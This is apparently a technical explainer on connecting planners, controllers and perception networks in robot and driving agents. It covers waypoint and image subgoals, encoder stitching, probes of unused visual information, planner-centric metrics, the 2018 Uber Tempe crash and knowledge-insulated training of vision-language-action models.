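*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (September 2026) found that a controller can deviate from the plan even when the planner passes it waypoints, although a target position leaves less room for interpretation than a sentence. The study adapted π0.5 so that its backbone writes up to seven waypoints and its action expert turns each one into as many as 32 actions. It found two mismatches between the planner and the controller.

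The first was that the planner wrote a plan one number at a time, while the controller used it one waypoint at a time. In simulation, each waypoint has eight values: six for the gripper's position and angle, one for open or closed, and one for duration. Seven waypoints therefore took 56 passes through the backbone, plus one to process the images and the instruction. A real robot with two arms needed up to 120 passes. Writing a plan took an average of 1,094 milliseconds, about twice as long as the movement that followed, so the arms were moving only 29 percent of the time.

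The remedy was to predict all the values of a waypoint in a single pass, based on the waypoints before it. A full plan then takes eight passes, however many joints the robot has. Planning time on the real robot fell to 125 milliseconds, and the arms moved 66 percent of the time. Success rates fell slightly, from an average of 96.7 to 95.9 percent on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 48 to 46 of 60 trials on the real robot.

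The second mismatch was that the controller had learned to work from the images and the instruction, and made almost no use of the target positions. When the study replaced each target with the arm's current position, in effect a command to stay still, success on LIBERO's long tasks stayed at 91.0 percent. The study also measured how much the arm's actions changed, relative to the change caused by starting the action expert from different random numbers. Replacing the target changed the actions only 0.6 percent as much, while swapping the main camera image changed them 281 percent as much.

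Writing whole waypoints doesn't solve this second problem, so the study changed how the controller receives the target. The simplest change was to feed the target into every layer of the action expert, but this gave the target too much influence. The distance from the arm's position to the target is roughly the sum of the actions the controller is learning to produce, so the controller could do well in training by dividing that distance into steps and making little use of the camera images.

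A restricted version worked better. It feeds in the target only during the early, coarse steps of generating an action. In training, it also adds random noise to the target and hides the target altogether 15 percent of the time.

| How the controller receives the target | Effect of erasing it on the actions | Response to camera images | Success on long tasks | Success lost when the target is erased |
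| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As an ordinary input | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| In every layer, unrestricted | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 points |
| In every layer, restricted | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

The unrestricted version used the older planner that writes one number at a time, so the rows differ in more than one way. The study also trained each version only once. On the real robot, the restricted version succeeded in 51 of 60 trials, which is too close to 46 to prove an improvement. In simulation, it still succeeded nearly 89 percent of the time after the targets were removed. LIBERO tasks therefore don't depend much on a plan, and a builder who tests only on them could easily miss a broken interface.

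### Images as the only link

*Dream What I Can* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes DreamCan, a system that separates the two networks much more. The planner is a video generator with 5 billion weights, trained on robot videos with no record of the actions. The controller has only 0.1 billion weights. The two train separately and share no gradients or representations. Only a short series of subgoal images passes between them, although the controller also receives the instruction and its own camera images.

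Words can be too vague for a task like Push-T, one of the test tasks, in which the robot has to push a T-shaped block into an exact position. A planner might write "rotate the T and then move it into place", but this doesn't specify where to touch the block or which way to push. A full video of the future would show both, but small errors build up from frame to frame, and the video stops being useful once the real block moves differently.

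DreamCan therefore uses only a few frames, and the main difficulty is choosing them. Evenly spaced frames can land on a mistake in the recording or on a moment when nothing useful is happening. Gao and colleagues instead gave each pair of frames a reachability score,

$$R(s_i, s_j) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau_{ij}}],$$

where $\tau_{ij}$ is the number of steps needed to get from $s_i$ to $s_j$ and $\gamma$ is 0.95. The score is near 1 if the second state is quick to reach. Another network estimated $U(s)$, the progress toward finishing the task. For each training video, they then chose $K$ frames that minimize

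$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[-w_r \log R(s_{t_{k-1}}, s_{t_k}) + w_s\Omega_k\right] - w_g U(s_{t_K}).$$

Here $\Omega_k$ penalizes uneven gaps, and the $w$ terms are weights. In one recording, the robot grasps a nut, drops it, and grasps it again about 100 steps later. The two grasps have a reachability of 0.80 because the states are nearly the same, so a plan can skip the failed attempt. A score based only on elapsed time would have been 0.004.

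The comparison below used the same controller design for Push-T and the long LIBERO tasks. The last column instead measures how often the planner produced a believable series of images that ended with blocks in a line.

| What the planner produces | Push-T | LIBERO, long tasks | Line of blocks (plan only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No planner | 58.0% | 79.2% | n/a |
| Language | 62.0% | 75.6% | 56.0% |
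| Dense video | 70.0% | 84.0% | 71.0% |
| Evenly spaced images | 72.0% | 82.4% | 69.0% |
| Selected images | 86.0% | 91.2% | 86.0% |

All the visual plans did better than language. On the LIBERO tasks, a language planner did worse than no planner. Which images the planner passed mattered about as much as switching from words to images, since evenly spaced images were no better overall than dense video. DreamCan also beat the much larger π0, which scored 76.0 percent on Push-T and 85.2 percent on LIBERO. Two other large pretrained models did as well as DreamCan or better. π0.5 matched it on Push-T and scored 92.4 percent on LIBERO. Lingbot-VA, which predicts future images and actions together, scored 89.0 percent on Push-T and 98.5 percent on LIBERO.

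On a real two-armed robot, with 20 trials per task, selected images led to success in 40 percent of trials at folding a box, 65 percent at packing new combinations of objects, and 55 percent at lining up cubes. Evenly spaced images reached 10, 20 and 25 percent on the same tasks, and dense video never exceeded 5 percent. These trials support selecting images carefully, but they didn't include a language planner, so they don't compare images with words.

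Generated images create another distribution mismatch, because a controller trained on real photographs may respond badly to a picture with a slightly misshapen cup. Ai and colleagues addressed this in π0.7 by including many generated images in the controller's training. A builder can also pass the controller both words and pictures, as π0.7 does. Its planner writes the next step, and a separate image generator with 14 billion weights draws the result for up to three cameras. The controller receives new images when the step changes or after four seconds.

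Ai and colleagues gave the controller subgoal images in only a quarter of its training examples. A picture of the near future makes the action much easier to work out, and they wanted the controller to work without pictures too. The images improved performance on unusual requests, such as picking up "an object I would use to eat soup". The image generator, which had learned from web data, could turn that description into a picture of the gripper at the right object.

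### What a learned vector adds

Some designs use both images and vectors. *PILOT* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one network encodes the current camera image and a goal image as vectors. A world model predicts the vector that each possible action would produce, and the robot searches for actions that bring it closer to the goal. PILOT uses a video model to supply nearer subgoals for this search. If the video model generates each subgoal as an image before it is encoded, a person can still inspect it.

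A planner can also skip the picture and predict the goal vector from an instruction. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) tested this with a method called LAGO, which succeeded 97 percent of the time in a simulated environment named Kingdom. With goals from LIV, an existing network that encodes words and images in a shared form, the success rate was 8.8 percent, or 52.6 percent after LIV was fine-tuned. In a second environment, the gap between LAGO and fine-tuned LIV was only about 7 points. A vector that captures a sentence's meaning may still be a poor target for control until it has been fitted to the task.

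The spacing of subgoals also matters when they are vectors. At a fixed difficulty in Kingdom, LAGO never succeeded with one subgoal, but succeeded 70 percent of the time with four and 84 percent with ten.

The most direct option is to give the controller the planner's internal activity. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) describes this design, in which a small action expert works from the hidden states of a larger VLM, as in π0. Other systems, such as DIAL, learn a separate vector to pass to the controller. Systems can also learn vectors from video with no action labels, but Poria and colleagues point out that these don't correspond directly to a robot's actions. Connecting them requires recordings that include real actions.

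### A rule for choosing

A builder should start by passing the controller subgoals written as sentences, and add other information only if the controller needs it to succeed when a person supplies the subgoals. Chen and colleagues' first test is a good model for this, and it doesn't require a finished planner.

If the person can complete the tasks with sentences, then sentences carry enough information. Adding points is useful if the controller goes to the wrong object. Adding images is useful if the hard part is a precise arrangement or a point of contact, provided there is enough video to train a generator. A learned vector makes sense when the planner has to learn from the controller's errors, or when no readable form carries enough information. It helps if the planner also writes a sentence, although the sentence may not match what the vector makes the controller do.

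The builder should then erase the subgoals and run the finished agent again. If its success rate doesn't fall, either the controller isn't using them or the test tasks don't need a plan.

This rule can fail in several situations:

- **The recordings are too uniform.** If each scene always leads to the same movement, the controller has no reason to learn what different commands mean. Chen and colleagues expect their method to work poorly with LIBERO's training data for this reason.
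- **The planner can't produce what a person can.** A person can trace a path for the gripper easily, but Gemini could not do it well. Video generators sometimes make blocks vanish. A simpler interface that the planner uses accurately may then work better.
- **The scene changes faster than the planner can respond.** A waypoint or an image goes out of date as soon as the cup moves, while "pick up the paper cup" remains correct. Less detail can be an advantage here if the controller has its own cameras.
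- **The controller lacks the skill.** A clearer description of the subgoal won't help an arm that cannot carry it out.

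## Connecting a perception network to the rest of the agent

A builder can't simply swap a better image encoder into the table-clearing robot's controller, because a controller trained on one encoder's vectors usually produces useless actions when given another's. Even when the connection works, the rest of the agent may not use the information the encoder has picked up, or the perception network's errors, though few, may occur where they matter most to the plan.

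### Why networks trained apart don't match

Suppose two encoders each turn a picture of a cup into two numbers. Encoder A's first number is the cup's distance to the right, and its second is the cup's distance forward, both in units of 10 centimeters. Encoder A therefore represents a cup 30 centimeters to the right and 40 centimeters forward as (3, 4). A controller trained with A learns to move the gripper right by the first number and forward by the second.

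Encoder B has learned the same thing with its axes rotated by a quarter turn, so it encodes $(x, y)$ as $(-y, x)$. The cup becomes $(-4, 3)$. If the builder connects B to A's controller, the gripper moves 40 centimeters left and 30 centimeters forward. B's output contains the same information as A's, and a controller trained with B would work just as well.

Training has no reason to prefer A's axes to B's. The layer after the encoder multiplies the encoding $e$ by a matrix of weights $W$. If a rotation $R$ turns every encoding, the weights $WR^{-1}$ cancel it:

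$$(WR^{-1})(Re) = We.$$

The loss is the same either way, so a network's arrangement depends on accidents such as its random starting weights and the order of the training examples. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small network several times on handwritten digits, compressing each image into two numbers. Plotted as points, the digits landed in different places each time, but the distances between them stayed about the same, as if someone had rotated or flipped the whole plot.

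Real encoders output far more than two numbers, and two of them may differ by more than a rotation. Moschella and colleagues assume that the angles between encodings stay the same across training runs. They cite many studies in which good networks learned similar representations, but acknowledge that researchers still debate how general this is.

### Connectors, stitching and relative representations

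Most VLMs join their parts with a connector, or projector, a small trained network that turns each of the encoder's vectors into a vector of the kind the language model uses for words. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) studied models in which only the connector, with about 16.7 million weights, was trained, while the encoder and the language model stayed frozen. The training data pairs images with text, and the loss measures how well the language model predicts the text. The gradient passes back through the frozen language model to the connector. Many other VLMs train the encoder too, which affects what the encoder retains. In the two-number example, a connector would learn to turn $(b_1, b_2)$ into $(b_2, -b_1)$, which restores (−4, 3) to (3, 4).

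Model stitching joins the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another. Moschella and colleagues trace the method to Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), who trained an extra layer to connect the two parts. Researchers have used it mainly to compare networks. If the combined network works with only a simple connecting layer, that suggests the two original networks encode their inputs in similar ways.

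A builder can also calculate the join without gradient descent. This requires anchors, which are pairs of inputs that present the same situation to both encoders. A standard calculation finds the matrix and offset that best map one encoder's anchor vectors onto the other's. If each encoding has two numbers, three anchors are enough to determine the matrix and offset, provided the vectors being mapped don't lie on a line.

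Relative representations remove the need for a map. Moschella and colleagues replace each encoding with a list of its similarities to the encodings of $k$ anchors:

$$r(x) = \big(\mathrm{sim}(e_x, e_{a_1}), \ldots, \mathrm{sim}(e_x, e_{a_k})\big), \qquad \mathrm{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

This similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so applying the same rotation to both doesn't change it. Here is the cup example with two anchors.

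| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cup | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |
| Similarity of cup to anchor 1 | 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.6 | 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.6 |
| Similarity of cup to anchor 2 | 8 / (5 × 2) = 0.8 | 8 / (5 × 2) = 0.8 |

Both encoders now give (0.6, 0.8), so a controller trained on these similarities could work with either. But the controller must be trained on similarities from the start, whereas a calculated map can connect networks that weren't designed to work together.

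The cosine also discards some information. A cup twice as far away, at (6, 8), gives the same (0.6, 0.8), so in this example the controller would receive the cup's direction but not its distance. If B added 10 to its first number for every input, the cup's similarity to anchor 1 would rise from 0.6 to 0.93. Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalization layers in many networks to keep the encodings centered and prevent such shifts.

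One test of the idea used two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different texts. Across about 20,000 shared words, the average similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.01 before conversion. After conversion with 300 anchors, it was 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other set was usually the same word.

### Swapping encoders in trained agents

Reinforcement learning makes anchors harder to use. The encoder changes throughout training, so the anchors' encodings move while the controller is learning from them, a problem that *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes as coordinate drift. *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by blending each new set of anchor encodings with the older ones. Reinforcement learning also has no ready-made pairs of matching observations, so *R3L* creates them by recoloring images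 or by replaying the same actions in two versions of a game started from the same random seed.

Their main test was CarRacing, a simple driving game seen from above. They trained agents on different grass colors, camera distances and rules, cut each network after its image-processing layers (the encoder), and joined encoders to controllers from other agents. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a calculated map in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*. Their method, SAPS, works on ordinary agents that have already finished training. They also tested it on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft.

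| Encoder and controller | Joined directly | Relative representations (R3L) | Calculated map (SAPS) | Agent trained as a whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green grass, with a green-grass controller from another run | 175 | 781 | 822 | 829 |
| Blue grass, with a red-grass controller | 130 | 793 | 808 | 852 |
| Distant camera, with a near-camera controller | 152 | 527 | 714 | 872 |
| Green grass, with a controller for slow driving | 148 | 268 | 764 | 996 |
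| LunarLander, white background, separate runs | −413 | not available | 19 | 221 |

The top row shows the mismatch most clearly. Both networks had trained on the same game with the same colors and differed only in their random starting point, yet joining them directly removed most of the score. Either repair restored nearly all of it, and changing the grass color made little further difference. R3L did badly on slow driving, but its slow-driving agents averaged only 624 even before their networks were separated. SAPS did better on slow driving, although its scores varied widely between pairs of networks.

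Stitching can save a lot of training time. Training a separate agent for each of the 16 combinations of four visual styles and four sets of rules would take 52 hours. Training four agents that together cover every style and every set of rules takes 13 hours, and stitching produces agents for the other 12 combinations.

Closely matching representations don't guarantee good control, so a builder should test a stitched robot on its task. After alignment, matching frames had nearly identical encodings in both games, with average similarities of 0.92 or more, but in LunarLander the stitched agents still scored far below the originals. With a controller trained for weaker gravity, the scores were below −200. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that a slight misalignment can push the lander off course and make it crash.

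These experiments used simple games, and their anchors were easy to produce in a simulator. On a real robot arm, two cameras recording the same scene at the same moment could supply anchors. Ricciardi and colleagues had not tried their method on a robot. They expect a single matrix and offset to be too simple when the observations or tasks differ greatly.

### Information in the encoder that the answer doesn't use

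A connector can deliver the right information without the language model using it. Fu and colleagues tested this on six tasks that require careful looking and little background knowledge. In one, the task is to pick which of four lettered dots in a photograph marks the same point as a dot in another photograph of the same scene. They asked a VLM the question in words. Separately, they compared the vectors that its encoder produced at each dot and chose the lettered dot whose vector was most similar to that of the original dot. For the depth task, they trained a small extra network to estimate distances from the encoder's output. They also gave the VLM a blank image to measure how well it could do by guessing.

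The table gives their results for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text.

| Task | Read directly from the encoder | VLM's answer | VLM's answer with a blank image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match a point across two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match a part across similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
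| Choose the nearer object | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match an artistic style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On several tasks the VLM did no better with the picture than without it. Three other encoders showed the same pattern, including two trained on images paired with text. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks when read directly, but it didn't produce the best VLM on any of them. A builder who picks the encoder that scores best on its own may therefore not get a better VLM.

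To locate the loss, Fu and colleagues repeated the direct reading at each layer of the connector and the language model. The information was mostly still there. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped only a little. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model one at a time, with the same number of adjustable weights and 5,000 examples per task. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped the most. In the matching tasks, it also increased the model's attention to the marked points.

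The comparison gives the encoder one advantage, because the direct reading uses the exact positions of the marked points, while the language model has to find them. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) avoided this with a probe, a small classifier that receives only the internal vector from which the VLM produces its answer. It tested six newer VLMs and found that the information could be lost in two places.

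When the task was to match exact copies of a squiggle, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 41 percent of the time, while the probe reached 64 percent. Correcting for the model's bias toward certain letters did not close the gap. When Zhang removed the signal that the probe relied on, or made it up to four times stronger, the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. So the comparison had reached the right place inside the model, but the model's answer didn't depend on it.

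When the model had to match parts of different objects, such as the left legs of two animals, the failure occurred earlier in the network. The model answered 43.8 percent of these questions correctly. The probe did no better, but a reading from the relevant image regions scored 16.3 points higher than the probe. The image vectors contained the information, but it never reached the point where the model forms its answer. Zhang traced the comparison to 32 attention heads, small components that carry information from one position in the input to another. Training only these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, or 16 such heads in another VLM, adjusted about 0.02 percent of the weights and raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points.

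Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common such failures are. They asked two VLMs about the color, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. When a VLM answered incorrectly, they used a probe to check whether the image vectors contained the correct answer. The vectors contained it in 84.4 percent of errors by LLaVA-1.6 and 70.0 percent of errors by Qwen2.5-VL.

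A probe can be wrong too, so they also calculated a lower bound on the share of errors in which the evidence was available. Let $u$ be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and $v$ that share after the object is blurred or covered. If the probe wrongly reports evidence in at most a share $1 - v$ of the errors where the evidence is absent, then the evidence was available in at least $1 - u/v$ of all errors. These lower bounds were 77.5 and 61.0 percent. Increasing the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not.

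Other 2026 results agree. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen on rendered scenes where an object's height in the picture gave a misleading clue to its distance. It recovered the right depth order from Qwen's internal vectors in 99.0 percent of cases, while Qwen's answers were right in 42.8 percent. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) studied 83 cases in which changing the image barely affected a VLM's answer. A simple classifier could detect the change from the encoder's output 72 to 79 percent of the time, but guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time, so this evidence is weaker than it first appears.

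Training can close at least some of these gaps. *DepthLM* brought a VLM's distance estimates up to the level of specialized vision networks by fine-tuning the VLM on text labels, without changing its architecture or loss. A practical way to test a robot's encoder is to train a small probe on its output to predict what the controller needs, such as the position of the paper cup. If the probe succeeds and the arm still misses, a better encoder probably won't help. However, all the studies above measured answers in words or numbers, and a controller that takes the encoder's vectors directly may use them better or worse than a language model does.

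### Perception errors that matter to the planner

Builders usually score a detector by how many objects it finds and how accurately it places them, but a planner depends on some of those objects far more than others. Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a car parked at the right-hand curb. One detector places the parked car a meter too far right, on the sidewalk, and the planner drives on as it should. Another places it a meter too far left, in the lane, and the planner brakes hard. Both errors are one meter, so a measure of distance error gives the detectors the same score.

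Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by its effect on the plan. They run a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each time, the planner outputs probabilities for where the car will be at several future moments. The score adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

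$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t \,\|\, q_t\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p(i)\ln\frac{p(i)}{q(i)},$$

where $p_t$ comes from the true objects and $q_t$ from the detected ones. A score of zero means that the detector's errors made no difference to the plan.

For the parked car, take a single future moment and just two outcomes, driving on and braking. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

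| Objects given to the planner | Drive on | Brake | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True position | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| One meter too far right | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| One meter too far left | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.99 |

The last score is $0.95\ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05\ln(0.05/0.90)$, which is more than 300 times the score for the error in the other direction. Philion and colleagues found that their metric agreed with people without special training significantly more often than the usual detection scores did.

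The metric measures how much the plan changes, not how dangerous the change is. Its scores also depend on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which evaluates perception in a similar way, warns that scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner, and that the builder must verify the planner first. For example, if a planner never reacts to pedestrians outside crosswalks, the metric won't penalize a detector for missing them.

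### Training perception for the plan

The planner's errors can also be used to train the perception networks. UniAD, a driving system from 2023, was an influential attempt at this. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes UniAD as organizing detection, tracking, mapping, motion prediction, a forecast of which space will be occupied, and planning around the final planning objective.

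The modules pass each other queries, which are learned vectors that each gather information about something in the scene, such as one vehicle. The planner uses the earlier modules' output to predict waypoints for the car (*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia*, 2024). Gradients from the planner can pass back through the queries to the detector. Each UniAD module was also trained on its own task, which partly answers Glasmachers's objection that joint training doesn't force a module to take on its intended role.

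UniAD's tests were open-loop, meaning that they compared its plans with recordings of human driving, so a bad plan never put the car in a new situation from which it had to recover. Some of UniAD's modules turned out to be unnecessary even by this measure. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presented UAD, which left out those modules and the hand-labeled 3D boxes. Its plans led to a collision within three seconds in 0.43 percent of cases, compared with 0.71 percent for UniAD, and it ran 3.4 times as fast.

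Philion and colleagues' metric and UniAD are now mainly of historical interest. Research systems in 2026 still build on the idea that perception should serve the plan, but they have changed most of the parts. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists several of UniAD's successors. VAD represents the scene with vectors instead of dense grids, which makes it much faster. ParaDrive runs its modules in parallel, and DiffusionDrive produces paths with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it.

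*UniTeD* (2026) directly tested combining perception and planning on NAVSIM, a benchmark whose 100-point score covers collisions, progress and comfort. With the same kind of diffusion planner, a unified system scored 89.5, 2.8 points higher than a system with separate perception and planning. Using diffusion for perception as well raised the score to 90.2. The gain supports joint design, but it is modest, and unifying the system makes it harder to replace one module at a time.

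### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what each part of the system did. Radar detected her first, and the labels after that came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

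| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Effect on the car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
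| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognizes an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman when the car was still about 110 meters away, and the system tracked her until the impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. The interface between classification and path prediction then turned the wrong labels into a wrong path. The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Because a single position gives no speed or direction, each new label made a person who was walking steadily across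 the road look like a new object, often a stationary one.

The label also determined where the software predicted an object would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and it treated anything labeled "other" as stationary. So even when the label stayed the same long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted movement along the road, although she was walking across it. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

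By the time the software recognized the emergency, the car was too close to stop within the software's braking limits. The software could decelerate the car at no more than 7 meters per second squared, and it could increase the deceleration by no more than 5 meters per second squared each second. Under those limits, a car traveling at 44.6 miles per hour needs about 42 meters to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 meters away when the software first changed the label to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, and about 22 meters away when it recognized the emergency. If the software had predicted the path correctly at 2.6 seconds, the car could have had just enough room to stop.

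The one-second delay came next. Uber had added it because the system sometimes detected hazards that weren't there, and the company didn't want the car to brake hard for them. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path while the operator took over if necessary, but it gave her no alert. After the second, the software calculated that full braking within its limits could no longer prevent a collision, and its design did not allow it to brake hard just to soften an impact. This was a second mismatch between modules, because the planner made up for false alarms in perception with a delay that also applied to real emergencies.

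The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own automatic braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and nothing determined which command the brakes would follow if the two systems conflicted. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

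The NTSB did not name a software mismatch as the probable cause. It named the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and she looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and kept her eyes there for the next 5. An attentive operator, the board found, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board's contributing factors were mostly about people and organizations:

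- Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against the inattention that automation encourages, all of which the board attributed to a weak safety culture
- the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The board found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk that its software would misclassify a person crossing the road and fail to predict her path.

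After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't prevent a collision. Uber also left Volvo's automatic braking on. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the board the revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

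## Training the networks in sequence or together

UniAD uses the planner's errors to adjust the perception networks. A builder can do the same wherever modules pass each other vectors, and doing so can either improve a pretrained network or destroy abilities it already had. The risk is greatest when a builder adds a small new network to a large pretrained one, as with the action expert and the VLM in π0.

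### Four training schemes

The builder can choose among four schemes:

1. Freeze the pretrained network and train only the new one. This takes the least memory and time, and the pretrained network keeps all its abilities. But the new network can use only what the pretrained one already encodes. Connectors between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model work this way.
2. Train everything jointly. Every weight can adapt to the robot's task, but training needs much more memory and time, and the new network's early errors change the pretrained weights.
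3. Train everything at once, with a stop-gradient between the networks. The pretrained network is then safe from the new network's errors, but it needs a training signal of its own. That means extra targets and extra computation.
4. Train the networks apart and join them later. Each one learns from clean inputs, and neither disturbs the other. However, each meets the other's mistakes for the first time when the builder joins them, so this scheme usually needs a second stage of training. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* went only partway, training each network in sequence on the output of the ones before it.

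### How a new action expert damages the backbone

A new action expert starts with random weights, and the gradient for the backbone passes through them. That gradient carries almost no useful information at first, as in Glasmachers's stacked modules. It can also overwrite what a pretrained backbone has learned.

This can happen even when the old and new tasks are compatible. Suppose the backbone has a single weight, $w = 1$, and outputs $w$. An existing text module uses this output and answers correctly as long as it is 1. A new action expert multiplies the output by its own weight $v$, and the correct action is also 1. The ideal solution is $v = 1$, which leaves the backbone unchanged.

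But suppose $v$ starts at −0.5. The loss is $(vw - 1)^2 = 2.25$, and its gradient for the backbone's weight is

$$2(vw - 1)\,v = 2(-1.5)(-0.5) = 1.5.$$

The gradient with respect to $w$ is positive, so the first step lowers $w$, although $w$ was already correct. If the steps are small, $w$ falls to about 0.87 while $v$ climbs to zero. Both then rise until their product is 1, at $w \approx 1.20$ and $v \approx 0.83$. The robot's action is now correct, but the text module receives a number that is 20 percent too large. With a stop-gradient, only $v$ would have moved, and it would have ended at 1. Joint training would also have left $w$ at 1 if $v$ had started at 1.

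### Knowledge insulation

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* at Physical Intelligence, the company that built π0. In one example, a person told π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and the robot picked up a piece of trash instead. To address this, they train the backbone and the action expert at the same time but give them different targets.

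The backbone learns to write actions as tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes text. A method called FAST produces the tokens from recorded movements. It converts each joint's movement over a chunk into a set of frequencies, rounds them, and merges common combinations into single tokens. The action expert learns the same movements as continuous numbers, using flow matching. The combined loss is

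$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{j} M_j \log p(y_{j+1} \mid x_{1:j}) \;+\; \alpha\, M^{\mathrm{act}} \left\lVert \omega - a - f(a^{\tau,\omega}) \right\rVert^2\right].$$

The first term is the usual loss for a language model. It is low when the backbone gives a high probability to each correct next token $y_{j+1}$, whether that token is part of a word or an action. $M_j$ is 1 for the tokens the model should predict and 0 for the rest. In the second term, $a$ is the recorded chunk of actions, $\omega$ is random noise, and $a^{\tau,\omega} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\omega$ is a mixture of the two. The action expert $f$ receives the mixture and estimates $\omega - a$, the difference between the noise and the actions. $M^{\mathrm{act}}$ is 0 for examples without robot actions, so the same training run can include captioned photographs and questions about images.

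The stop-gradient sits in the attention layers, the only place where the backbone and the expert interact. In such a layer, each position in the input produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a position's query with the keys of other positions, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights. For the action expert's positions, Driess and colleagues compute

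$$[P_{ab}, P_{aa}] = \mathrm{softmax}\big[\,Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b)^{\top},\; Q_a K_a^{\top}\big], \qquad E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa} V_a,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $a$ marks the action expert, $b$ marks the backbone, and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. The softmax turns the matches into weights. The expert still has full access to the backbone's keys and values, but the error in the movement stops at $K_b$ and $V_b$. The backbone never attends to the expert's positions, so the error has no other route into it. The two terms of the loss now train separate weights, which means the builder no longer has to balance them and can set $\alpha$ to 1.

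Driess and colleagues also block attention between the action tokens and the continuous actions. Both describe the same movement, so the model could otherwise learn to copy one from the other during training.

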